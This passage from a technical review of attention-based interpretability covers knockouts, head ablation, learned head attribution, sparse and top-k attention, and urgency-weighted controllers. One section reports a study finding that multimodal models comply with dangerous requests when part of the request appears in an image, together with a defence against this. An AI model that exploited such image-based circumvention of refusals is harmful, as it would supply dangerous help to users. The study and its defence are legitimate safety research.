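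Results from one model family may not hold for another. Geva and colleagues also set the output of ten consecutive attention layers or feed-forward layers to zero at the subject's last token. They found that early feed-forward layers were the main source of the facts the model associates with a subject. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than feed-forward layers at that position.

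### Information that takes another route

A knockout with little effect doesn't prove that the blocked source was irrelevant. In an appendix, *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes blocking the final token of a prompt from attending to the question in every text layer. The model still answers, although often differently, because tokens between the question and the answer can still attend to the question and pass its content on to the final token. The experiment therefore measures how much the final token gains from attending to the question directly, in addition to what it receives through those intermediate tokens.

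*Ask Twice, Look Twice* found that blocking the relays too gave less clean results. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026) instead blocks several routes separately in models that answer questions about audio. One knockout blocks attention from the answer to the audio, a second from the prompt to the audio, and a third from the answer to the prompt. The paper applies them mainly to examples that the model reliably solves without any intervention, since a knockout reveals little about an answer that was already wrong.

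A large effect also needs careful interpretation. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that a knockout shows that a model gets worse without a path, but not that the model normally uses it. Part of the damage may come from rescaling the other weights, which is severe if the blocked source was an attention sink. The paper therefore adds a patching experiment, which runs the model on a different input, copies the hidden states of certain tokens from that run into the original one, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Patching replaces information instead of cutting it off, so the receiving layers still get the kind of states they normally receive.

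### Head ablation

Head ablation disables an entire attention head, regardless of which tokens it attends to. The experimenter sets the head's output to zero before the layer sums the outputs of its heads, runs the rest of the network and records the change in the model's output.

In an early result of this kind, Voita and colleagues showed that most heads can be pruned (cited in Dangal and Shakya, 2026, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*). This counts against any explanation that treats every head's map as equally informative. It also makes averaging over heads hard to justify, because the average gives dispensable heads the same weight as necessary ones.

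A single attention head can still have a large effect. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a Gemma model, three of the six heads with the largest causal effects are in the same layer. Knocking out one head in that layer reduced the experimenters' ability to steer the model's answers by 12.8%, 48 times the effect of a random control.

Ablating one head at a time can also miss heads that can substitute for each other, just as deletion tests can miss redundant words. In experiments at Anthropic, described in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku to change its answer. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention weights of all the other heads. They suspect a "hydra" effect, in which a head in a later layer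 starts attending to a position once an earlier head has stopped.

An attention head may also have more than one function. Anthropic researchers note in Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online journal for interpretability research, that heads can behave quite differently on a broad range of text than on a specific dataset. Ablating a head on a set of factual questions therefore shows only what it does for those questions.

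### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* divides faithfulness into two conditions that are useful for judging these experiments. The first, agreement, requires an explanation to predict the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out. Let $\Delta\ell$ be the observed change in the score of an output token (its logit, the number that goes into the final softmax) and $\Delta\hat\ell$ the change that the explanation predicts. Agreement then means

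$$|\Delta\ell-\Delta\hat\ell|\le\xi$$

for a chosen tolerance $\xi$. The second condition, validity, requires that training has prepared the model for the intervention. The paper faults gradients for lack of agreement, since they describe very small changes while people usually care about large ones. It faults deletion tests on ordinary models for lack of validity.

A heat map of attention weights can't be put to the agreement test on its own, because the weights are shares of an average, not changes in an output. Testing it requires a rule for converting weights into predicted effects, such as "twice the weight means twice the effect". For Qwen3-4B, the rule would have to predict no effect on accuracy in the late layers, however large the weights were, and a substantial effect in the early layers.

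Knockouts supply the observed change, $\Delta\ell$, against which such a rule could be checked, but their own validity is doubtful. They hide selected earlier tokens from a position, whereas training normally hides only later ones. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* measured how far seven models took up a value shown in the prompt, and how much of this influence a knockout removed. In one case, the knockout's effect was 3.41 times as large as the influence it was supposed to remove. Cutting a path can't undo more than the path contributed, so most of that effect must have been disruption. The paper sensibly compares every knockout with a matched random one, since disruption alone should show up in both.

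The other way to make an intervention valid is to train the model with it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* introduces Steerling-8B, which was trained on texts in which a special symbol replaced random tokens. Replacing a token with that symbol is therefore a valid intervention for this model. The training did not include cutting the link between two particular positions in one layer, so it does not make that intervention valid.

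### More attention without better results

Dangal and Shakya tested directly whether behaviour follows attention. They started from the idea that function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation) hold the context of a sentence and pass it on to later words. If so, more attention to them should help. They added a bonus $\delta$ to the score of every function token, in all layers and heads,

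$$\alpha_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\left(e_{ij}+\delta\cdot[\,j\text{ is a function token}\,]\right),$$

and tried values of $\delta$ up to 2. With the largest bonus, the mean weight on function tokens five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in Llama-3.2-1B. These are increases of 16% and 24% relative to what the tokens had before, and amount to less than 0.3% of a head's total attention for a token.

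| Model | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement at any distance |
| Llama-3.2-1B | No significant improvement at any distance |
| OPT-1.3B | Up to 2.8 points better at 10 to 30 tokens, up to 1.5 points worse at 40 to 90 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Up to 5.0 points worse, from only two runs |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes a model's processing but doesn't drive it. They argue that function tokens help through the information in their hidden states. In GPT-2, adding new commas at clause boundaries damaged predictions 80 tokens away about a quarter as much as adding random words did. A new comma gets its own hidden state, whereas the attention bonus only increases the weight on existing states.

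The explanation is plausible because a head's output depends on both weights and values, but the experiment doesn't fully support the conclusion. Dangal and Shakya checked the change in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although many of the expected improvements that failed to appear were at distances of 40 or more. The measured rise is also oddly small, given that a bonus of 2 multiplies a function token's weight relative to any other token's by about 7.4 within a head. They also applied the same bonus to every head, including heads for which function tokens are useless, so harm in those heads could have hidden any benefit in a few others.

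A second experiment compared how attention fades with distance with how well models retrieve facts. Each prompt contained four similar sentences with invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, average attention had dropped from its level at five tokens by 82% in OPT-1.3B and by 90% in Llama-3.2-1B. OPT ranked the right name first in 84% of trials and Llama in 58.5%. The model whose attention faded less therefore did better, although Dangal and Shakya read the results as the opposite of what fading attention would predict. Both models did improve with distance, from about 36% at ten tokens, while average attention fell. This is stronger evidence for their view, but it is still uncertain because increasing the distance also changed the spacing between the sentences.

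### The same attention in failures and successes

Language models sometimes use a word right after being told not to. A natural explanation is that the instruction draws the model's attention to the forbidden word. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 2,500 prompts. Each prompt had an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and included an instruction not to use that word. The model's most likely answer contained the forbidden word for 624 of the prompts.

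Rana measured attention from the position where the answer begins and averaged it over heads and layers. The figures are for prompts where the model would have given the forbidden word at least 80% of the time without the instruction.

| Attention to | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| The forbidden word in the instruction | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| "Do not" | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| The question | 0.211 | 0.213 |

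The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 89.6% of failures, but also in 92.6% of successes, so the figure for failures alone is not strong support for the natural explanation. The first version of the paper did not measure how common the pattern was among successes, and Rana added the comparison in a corrected version. Many published heat maps likewise show what a model attended to when it made a mistake, but not whether it attends to the same things when it gets the answer right.

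In the last layer, the output of attention lowered the forbidden word's logit by 1.2 in successes and by 0.8 in failures, even though the heads' average weights were nearly the same in both. The feed-forward network's effect differed more. It raised the logit by 9.7 in successes and 12.4 in failures.

Rana then tested causes by patching one layer at a time, replacing the state at the answer position with the state from a run without the instruction. In successes, this raised the probability of the forbidden word by up to 0.38. In failures, it lowered the probability by up to 0.15, which suggests that the instruction had made the word more likely. Replacing only the attention layer's output changed the probability by at most 0.10 in either direction.

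The study covers one model, and an average over all heads could hide a few that behave differently in failures. Rana leaves knockouts of particular heads to future work. The result does rule out using this average to predict when the model will disobey. Comparing the word's probability with and without the instruction worked better, though still not well. The instruction raised the probability in 27.2% of failures and 12.8% of successes.

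### Attention to dangerous objects in images

Park, Seo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Attention Misses Visual Risk* that low attention can itself cause a failure. They studied models that accept both images and text. These models often refuse a dangerous request made in words but comply when part of it is in a picture. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B "How can I make the item in the image?" with pictures of either harmless objects, such as chairs, or weapons and explosives. The attention maps showed little weight on the object in either case.

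They also measured how well the model's hidden states separated safe requests from unsafe ones, using the squared distance between the two groups' average states relative to the spread within each group. The separation was low in all layers. Adding a warning to refuse unsafe questions changed neither the attention maps nor the separation. Adding a short text description of the picture increased both, and adding the warning as well increased the separation further.

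This shows that attention to the object and recognition of the risk rise together, but Park and colleagues changed attention only indirectly. The description puts the dangerous object into the text, where the model is already better at refusing. When they removed the picture and kept the description, the separation fell, so the picture contributes, but it still isn't clear whether extra attention to the object made the difference. An experimenter could test this by raising the weights on the object without adding text, or by adding the description and blocking attention to the object. Their defence based on this finding reduced the success rate of attacks by 19.4% on average, but it also alters the model's internal states to make it refuse, so its success doesn't isolate the role of attention.

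### Learning which heads to rely on

Rana's result and Dangal and Shakya's result are both about attention averaged over many heads. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) treat each head separately and learn how much to rely on it. In one of their examples, Phi-3.5-mini is given a report of a football game and generates a statement that a kicker scored from 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 gave high weight to these three numbers in the report, while two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging over all heads gave the highest score to an apparently arbitrary token.

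Their method, AT2, gives a source such as a sentence or token the score

$$\tau_s=\sum_{h}\theta_h\,A_h(s),$$

where $A_h(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to the source, averaged over the tokens of the output in question, and $\theta_h$ is a learned coefficient. An invented example with two heads shows what the coefficients do. Head 1 gives source A a weight of 0.6 and source B 0.1. Head 2 gives A 0.1 and B 0.8. The average ranks B first, by 0.45 to 0.35. If removing sources shows that head 2's weights say little about the output, training might set the coefficients to 1 and 0.1. Source A then scores 0.61 and source B 0.18.

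To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and removed about half of the sources at random from each, 32 separate times. They removed a source by masking it in all layers and heads, so that no other token could pass on its content. Each time, they recorded the probability that the model would still produce the same output. They then trained the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining sources correlated as closely as possible with these probabilities. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but only has to be done once. Scoring a new text afterwards takes less than half the time of a single run.

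AT2 was tested on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a reasoning model from DeepSeek, with 400 new examples per dataset. One test removed the five highest-scoring sources and measured how much less probable the output became. Another removed random sets of sources and compared the predicted order of the effects with the actual order. On both tests, AT2 did better than gradients and average attention, and about as well as methods that perform many removals for every new text. These results held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did particularly poorly. Coefficients from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those from the task itself.

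This is the best evidence so far that attention weights in language models contain information about what influenced the output. If they didn't, no choice of coefficients could predict the effect of removals in new texts. But the weights alone are not enough, because removals are needed to show which heads to trust. The weights then show what those heads attended to in a particular text. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same approach to regions of an image, with one coefficient for each of the model's 1,152 heads (36 in each of 32 layers).

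AT2 comes closer to agreement than any heat map because it makes predictions that its makers tested. However, the second test checks only the order of the effects, which is easier to get right than their size. AT2 also adds up the sources' scores, so it can't represent cases where either of two sentences would have been enough. Its validity is no better than that of other knockouts, since these models were not trained with half their context masked. A high coefficient also doesn't prove that a head carries the information, because the head may just attend to the same places as the heads that do.

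### Why a head attends where it does

Kamath and colleagues study why a model attends to particular words, whereas AT2 concerns the effect of attention on the output. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Their earlier method traced this answer to the first "Sally", which in effect means that the model wrote the name because it attended to the name. They didn't consider this a useful explanation, because it doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

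Their new method uses the fact that a head's score depends on two states, one at the reading position and one at the position it may attend to. They break each state down into features, which are directions in the space of states that tend to have a recognisable meaning, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". If feature $f_i$ is present with strength $a_i$ at the reading position and $f_j$ with strength $b_j$ at the other, the score is

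$$e=\sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\,\left(f_i^\top W f_j\right)+\text{bias and error terms},$$

where the matrix $W$ combines the head's query and key computations. Each term shows how much one pair of features adds to the score. Suppose "yellow" has strength 2 at the reading position, "banana" has strength 3 at the other, and their product through $W$ is 0.5. The pair then adds 3 to the score. In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that retrieve the name respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the first "Sally", only where these heads compute their scores, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead.

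They also compute how much a head contributes to a later feature by multiplying the head's attention weight by a factor for what its value adds to that feature. Together, the two calculations connect a weight to its cause and its effect.

In the clearest case, the model is asked whether a banana is yellow and answers "Yes". Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others when they don't. Kamath and colleagues weakened "yellow" and added "red" in the input from which these heads compute their queries. The first group of heads then attended less to "banana", the second group attended more, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads appear to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. Shuffling the attention weights of a film-review classifier usually changed little, but in the banana example a targeted change in what a few heads attended to reversed the answer.

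Changing "No" to "Yes" took stronger interventions, which again raises the question of validity. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* would accept a change to a feature only within the feature's normal range. The method's features also don't capture all of a state, and in a multiple-choice example, the part they missed obscured how the model had worked out which answer was correct. The formula also explains a position's score, but the attention weight depends on the scores of all the other positions too, because softmax normalizes the scores together. To explain why a head attended to one word, one may need to know why it didn't attend to the others, and for now Kamath and colleagues have to look for those reasons by hand.

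## Top-k selection and other designs that restrict what a model can use

A designer can rule out connections from the start, rather than knocking them out of a trained model. If the last step of a film-review classifier receives only three words of each review, the other words cannot directly affect that step. An explanation that leaves them out is right about this by construction, with no experiment needed. How useful the explanation is depends on where the restriction sits in the network and how the model picks the three words.

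### Keeping the k highest scores

Softmax can't provide this guarantee because it gives every input a positive weight. Top-k selection can. The model scores every input, sorts the inputs by score, keeps the $k$ highest and discards the rest. If $S$ is the set it keeps, the weights are

$$\alpha_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_{j\in S}\exp(e_j)} & \text{if } i\in S,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

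This version renormalises the remaining weights so that they sum to 1. A designer can also compute an ordinary softmax, then set the discarded weights to zero without rescaling the others, so they sum to less than 1. The table shows both versions for the three-word review, whose scores are 2, 1 and 0.

| Method | waste | sleep | movie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Top 2, renormalised | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
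| Top 2, not renormalised | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Sparsemax | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo introduced in 2016, finds the valid set of weights closest to the scores. It subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and replaces negative results with zero,

$$\alpha_i=\max(e_i-\tau,\,0),$$

with $\tau$ chosen so that the weights sum to 1. Here $\tau$ is 1 and "waste" gets everything. If the scores were 1, 0.5 and 0, $\tau$ would be 0.25 and the weights 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The number of inputs that sparsemax keeps therefore depends on the scores, while top-k always keeps $k$, whether one input matters or fifty do.

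An entropy penalty is a weaker restriction. It adds a multiple of the entropy, $-\sum_i\alpha_i\ln\alpha_i$, to the training loss. Entropy is zero when one input has all the weight and largest when all weights are equal, so training favours concentrated weights. Softmax still computes them, however, so none is exactly zero. Learned gates can have the same limitation. *Warranted Attention* (Yu and Ha, 2026) multiplies each input's contribution by a gate that always stays above 0.05. On HotpotQA, a set of questions with supporting and distracting passages, the gates averaged 0.89 for supporting passages and about 0.5 for distractors. The distractors had less influence on the prediction, but an explanation that left them out would be only approximately true.

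With top-k, the guarantee can be exact. Let $x_S$ be the contents of the selected inputs and $G$ everything the model computes after the selection:

$$y=G(x_S,S),\qquad S=\text{top-}k(x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

Two texts that lead to the same selection with the same contents produce the same output, however much their discarded inputs differ. But the selection $S$ depends on all the inputs, so the formula doesn't imply that the discarded inputs had no influence. The same is true of a drone that responds only to its nearest neighbours, because the positions of all the drones determine which ones are nearest.

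### An agent that steers by ten patches

In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) built game-playing agents around top-k selection. The agent shrinks each frame to 96 by 96 pixels and slides a 7 by 7 pixel window across it in steps of 4 pixels. This gives 23 positions in each direction, or 529 overlapping patches. The agent computes a query and a key, each with four components, from the raw colours of each patch. It then uses the queries and keys to compute a 529 × 529 matrix $A$ of attention weights.

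Each row of the matrix sums to 1, and Tang and colleagues interpret it as a vote. Patch $i$ divides one vote among all the patches, including itself, and the importance of patch $j$ is the total it receives:

$$I_j=\sum_{i=1}^{529}A_{ij}.$$

The agent keeps the $K=10$ patches with the most votes. It has no value vectors and computes no weighted average, so it uses the attention weights only to choose the patches. The controller, a recurrent network with 16 units, then receives only the coordinates of the ten patch centres (20 numbers), without the contents of any patch.

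Gradient training doesn't suit this design, because a small change in the parameters usually leaves the selection unchanged. Tang and colleagues instead used an evolution strategy, which repeatedly tries 256 variants of the agent's 3,667 parameters and moves towards those that score well. They tested the agent on CarRacing, where a car seen from above has to follow a winding track, and DoomTakeCover, where the player dodges fireballs. CarRacing counts as solved at an average score of 900, and the agent reached 914. DoomTakeCover counts as solved at 750, and the agent reached 1,125. The patches it selected were mostly on the edges of the road in CarRacing, and on fireballs and walls in DoomTakeCover.

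The agent also performed well despite changes that were irrelevant to the game. Black bars down both sides of the racing screen lowered its score only to 900, while the score of an agent that compresses the whole image into a summary fell from 901 to 166. The guarantee alone doesn't explain this robustness, since the bars could have changed the vote, though they evidently didn't change it enough to affect the score much.

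Pinto and Tavares (2025), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, replaced the patches with proto-objects, connected regions of similar colour. A racing frame contains about 13 of them. Their agent could work with a single selected region, and the controller received only that region's centre. They also retrained the patch agent with a smaller training budget to make the comparison fair.

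| Agent | CarRacing | DoomTakeCover |
|---|---|---|
| Patches, K = 10, original training | 914 | 1,125 |
| Patches, K = 10, retrained | 889 | 959 |
| Proto-objects, k = 1 | 910 | 931 |
| Proto-objects, k = 10 | not tested | 1,193 |

(The ten-object agent also had larger queries, keys and image filters.)

In the racing game, the agent selects the smaller area of grass, which usually points in the direction of the next turn. The controller receives only that part of the frame, which doesn't include the road.

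### What gets past the selection

The voting rule lets discarded patches influence the result. In every frame, 519 of the 529 votes come from patches that the agent then discards. An invented example with three patches and $K=1$ illustrates the possible effect.

| Vote cast by | For A | For B | For C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

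Patch B wins. If patch C changed to give 0.8 to A and 0.1 to B, and the other votes stayed the same, A would win by 1.8 to 0.9 and the controller would receive a different position. Patch C would have changed the action without being selected. Discarded patches also affect how the others vote, because softmax divides each vote among all the patches. In the proto-object racing agent, Pinto and Tavares note that the red markings at corners can "vote" for the grass next to them, and so reinforce the correct turning side.

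The clearest case is an experiment in which Tang and colleagues replaced the grass with random noise and trained new agents. These agents selected only patches of noise and never the road, but they still scored 452 with $K=5$, 577 with $K=10$ and 660 with $K=20$. The controller apparently used the selected patches to determine where the road was not, and steered away from them. Someone looking only at those patches would not see the road the car was following, but moving the road would also move the noise and so change the car's path.

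Encoded states are less of a problem for this agent than for text classifiers, because attention scores patches of raw pixels before any network has mixed them. However, neighbouring patches overlap, so a discarded patch can share 21 of its 49 pixels with a selected one. The controller also has a memory, so an action may depend on positions it received several frames earlier. The highlights in one frame therefore do not show everything the action could depend on. Tang and colleagues mention that a designer could give the controller features from a larger area around each patch. This would weaken the guarantee further, since those features could contain information from most of the screen.

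Selection also doesn't show that the controller used an input. In DoomTakeCover, the patch agent selects fireballs, which suggests that it dodges them. Pinto and Tavares's agent with one selected object ignored the fireballs. It tracked the rightmost monster and moved steadily from side to side, which works because the monsters aim at the player's current position. Its score did not differ significantly from the patch agent's, so Pinto and Tavares suggest that the patch agent's controller may also rely on regular movement and ignore the fireball coordinates it receives, though similar scores are weak evidence of similar strategies. A better test would be to give the controller false fireball coordinates and see whether its movements change. Researchers on driving models have similarly filtered out highlighted regions that had no effect on the steering.

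The selected patches can still help a developer find a fault. When Tang and colleagues added a fake lane beside the real one, the agent crossed over and drove on it. The highlighted patches had also moved to the fake lane, which suggests looking for the error in the selection step.

### Whether sparse weights find the right inputs

In most tests of attention, the experimenters don't know which input mattered. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) uses a task in which they do. Each example is a mosaic of nine small photographs. One shows a car, a plane or a bird, and the model has to identify which. The other eight show other things and are drawn independently of the answer. The training data don't identify the relevant photograph, but the experimenters know which it is and can check after training how often it gets the highest attention weight.

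They compared softmax, an entropy penalty, sparsemax, spherical softmax (weights proportional to the squared scores) and hard attention, which passes on only the highest-scoring photograph (top-k with $k=1$). They averaged either the raw photographs or features that a network had computed separately from each photograph.

| Method | Accuracy, raw | Right photograph first, raw | Accuracy, features | Right photograph first, features |
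|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0% | 79.8% | 95.1% | 86.2% |
| Entropy penalty | 94.8% | 80.0% | 95.4% | 83.6% |
| Sparsemax | 95.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% | 85.5% |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2% | 91.1% | 95.1% | 91.3% |
| Hard attention | 92.1% | 87.6% | 74.5% | 86.5% |

With softmax on raw photographs, a model that relied only on the highest-weighted photograph, and guessed among the three answers whenever that photograph was the wrong one, would be right about 86.5% of the time. The real model was right 95% of the time, so it must often have used the relevant photograph while giving another a higher weight. For hard attention, the same calculation gives 91.8%, close to the actual 92.1%. Selection made the explanation more reliable in this sense, but it lowered accuracy.

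The improvement doesn't seem to come from sparsity itself, though. The entropy penalty concentrated the weights without improving them. When the model averaged features, spherical softmax found the right photograph most often, even though its weights were more spread out than those of ordinary softmax. On a simpler artificial dataset, sparsemax did no better than softmax (77.1% against 77.8%). Hard attention reached 97% accuracy on that dataset but ranked the right segment first only 12% of the time. These two figures can hardly both describe strict selection, because a classifier that received only an irrelevant segment would have to guess.

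Pandey and colleagues also show that a model can be accurate while its attention weights are wrong. In one artificial example with three classes, the network learned to give high scores to the relevant segments of two classes but not of the third. It could still recognise the third class because the average looked like neither of the other two. The model was right every time, but gave the relevant segment the highest weight in only about 67% of cases.

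In text classifiers, an attention weight of zero excludes one encoded state, but information about the word at that position may still reach the output through other states, because each state can draw on many input words. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) compared softmax with sparser alternatives in recurrent and Transformer classifiers. They measured how widely the influence on each encoded state was spread over the input words, on a scale from 0 (one word) to 1 (all words equally). For the recurrent model on film reviews, the average was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. The lowest average they reported was 0.46, for a Transformer with sparsemax on newsgroup posts.

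They also report that the rank correlation between attention and the importance of input words fell as they made attention sparser. Part of this fall may come from the measure. They used a version of Kendall's tau for rankings with ties,

$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{N_1N_2}},$$

where $C$ and $D$ are the same counts as before, and $N_1$ and $N_2$ count the pairs that each ranking leaves untied. Suppose sparse attention gives 10 words of a 200-word review different positive weights and the other 190 a weight of zero. Only 1,945 of the 19,900 pairs are then untied in the attention ranking. Even if every one of these agrees with a complete importance ranking, $\tau_b$ is only 0.31. Sparse attention can identify the most important words perfectly and still get a low score.

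Another of their results is ambiguous. They measured how evenly importance was spread over the input words and found that this evenness correlated negatively, from −0.41 to −0.94, with the parameter that controls sparsity. They conclude that sparser attention spreads importance more widely. But they define the parameter so that higher values mean sparser attention, so a negative correlation would mean that sparser attention concentrates importance. Their more cautious conclusion is better supported. Sparse weights may identify influential states, but Meister and colleagues found no way to get from those states to a small set of influential words.

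### Training encoders to keep words apart

If mixed states are the problem, changing the encoder may help more than changing the weights. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how similar a recurrent network's states are by their conicity, the average cosine between each state and the mean of all states:

$$\text{conicity}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos(h_i,\bar h).$$

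A conicity of 1 means all the states point in the same direction. Ordinary recurrent encoders had values between 0.43 and 0.77. Similarity this high helps explain why shuffling the weights changed so little, so Mohankumar and colleagues added conicity to the training loss. On film reviews (IMDB), conicity fell from 0.69 to 0.08 and accuracy from 89.5% to 88.5%. On the shorter SST sentences, conicity fell from 0.68 to 0.20 and accuracy from 81.8% to 80.0%.

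They report that the new weights ranked the hidden states by importance more accurately and agreed more closely with gradients, and that shuffling them changed the model's predictions more. On Yelp reviews, where punctuation makes up 11.0% of the text, the ordinary model gave it 28.6% of its attention. Human judges preferred the new model's weights for 72.3% of the reviews, which is evidence that the weights are plausible but not that they are faithful.

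*Staying True to Your Word* presents methods meant to keep each state close to the word at its position. One method, tying, penalises the squared distance between the state and that word's vector. Another also trains the encoder to predict masked words. The table shows F1 scores (0 to 100) and how far they fell when the experimenters shuffled the learned weights.

| Dataset | F1, ordinary | F1, tying | F1, masked words | Fall, ordinary | Fall, tying | Fall, masked words |
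|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 83.5 | 82.8 | 5.0 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 87.1 | 87.5 | 13.4 | 43.3 | 26.5 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 95.0 | 95.2 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 91.4 | 91.5 | 14.1 | 43.2 | 66.0 |
| Anemia | 92.4 | 91.3 | 89.7 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 37.7 |

Using the output layer to classify each state on its own shows why. In an example from the ordinary model, most words alone gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence, so it hardly mattered which of them had the weight. With tying, neutral words stayed near 50%. The tied model's output therefore depends much more on its attention weights, although this doesn't show that the weights rank the words correctly. The method is also less effective in deeper models. With three recurrent layers instead of one, shuffling lowered F1 on IMDB by only 1.4 points for the ordinary model and 21.3 for the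 tied model.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, leave the encoder alone and multiply each state by a learned score $s$ for the word itself, which is the same in every text:

$$c=\sum_i \alpha_i\,s_{x_i}h_i.$$

They tested the result by removing words from the text and rerunning the whole model. With additive attention and the simplest way of computing $s$, the gains depended on how they ranked the words.

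| Ranking | Decisions changed by removing the top word | Share of words removed before the decision changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, ordinary model | 8.4% | 44% |
| Weight, with word scores | 7.3% | 39% |
| Weight × gradient, ordinary model | 11.7% | 32% |
| Weight × gradient, with word scores | 14.0% | 17% |

On hospital discharge summaries, the last ranking needed about 44 removals on average to change a decision, compared with 220 without the word scores. The raw weights improved slightly on one test and got worse on the other. This difference probably arises because the gradient with respect to $\alpha_i$ includes $s_{x_i}$, so the combined ranking reflects the word scores, while a heat map of $\alpha_i$ leaves them out. Chrysostomou and Aletras made attention more useful as one part of an explanation, but their results don't support using the weights alone as an explanation.

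### Selection in large language models

Large language models use top-k selection mainly to save computation. Ordinary attention does its full computation between every token and every earlier one, which adds up in long texts. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced its version in September 2025 with the experimental model V3.2-Exp. For each token the model processes, a small component that needs little computation scores all the earlier tokens. The main attention then reads only the 2,048 with the highest scores, which is 1.6% of a 128,000-token text.

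The selection shows which tokens the main attention could not read directly at a given layer and position. A discarded token may still affect the answer, because an earlier position may have read it and stored its content in a state that the model selects later. Similarly, when experimenters blocked the direct connection from a question to the end of a prompt, information from the question still got there through intermediate tokens. The 2,048 selected tokens are also far too many to serve as an explanation, and softmax distributes weight among them as before. When a text is shorter than 2,048 tokens, the selection excludes nothing and so does not narrow the explanation.

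Other researchers make attention sparse to understand it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) further trains an existing language model with a penalty on attention connections, while requiring it to predict text as well as before. For the tasks studied, the relevant computation then concentrated in a small number of heads and connections. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, traces this line of work to a model that predicts how objects in a scene will move and interact, trained with a penalty on the number of attention connections.

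This kind of sparsity is more useful for explanation than a fixed $k$, because training removes connections the model can do without rather than keeping a set number. But the remaining connections still link encoded states, not words, and *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* says that sparse circuits "should not be treated as complete explanations of model behaviour". Like training on texts with missing words, this training also produces a different model, and equal performance at predicting text doesn't show that it reaches its answers in the same way as the original.

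## How controllers weight sensor inputs by urgency

A robot crossing a station hall may have three people around it at one moment and twelve a few seconds later. Most neural networks accept only inputs of a fixed length, so the robot's controller needs a way to combine data about a varying number of people. Attention can do this because a weighted average of vectors has the same length however many vectors go into it. The controller can also give more weight to obstacles that call for a quicker response, and an observer may then read the weights as a list of the dangers the robot is responding to.

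Whether that reading is justified depends partly on whether a designer calculated the weights from a formula for urgency or a network learned them during training.

### Time to collision

A common measure of urgency is time to collision, the gap to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If obstacle $i$ is at distance $d_i$ and closes at speed $u_i$, its time to collision $T_i$ and a weight proportional to the inverse of that time are

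$$T_i=\frac{d_i}{u_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{1/T_i}{\sum_j 1/T_j}.$$

An invented example with three obstacles shows how this differs from weighting by distance.

| Obstacle | Distance | Closing speed | Time to collision | Weight by inverse distance | Weight by inverse time | Top two by inverse time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 m | 0.5 m/s | 4 s | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| B | 6 m | 3 m/s | 2 s | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
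| C | 10 m | 1 m/s | 10 s | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0 |

Obstacle A is the nearest, but B will arrive in half the time, so it gets twice the weight. The last column applies top-k selection with $k=2$ and renormalises, so C drops out of the average. An attention layer would produce the same weights as the formula if its scores were $-\ln T_i$, because $\exp(-\ln T_i)=1/T_i$. A network could therefore learn to weight inputs by urgency without anyone programming the rule.

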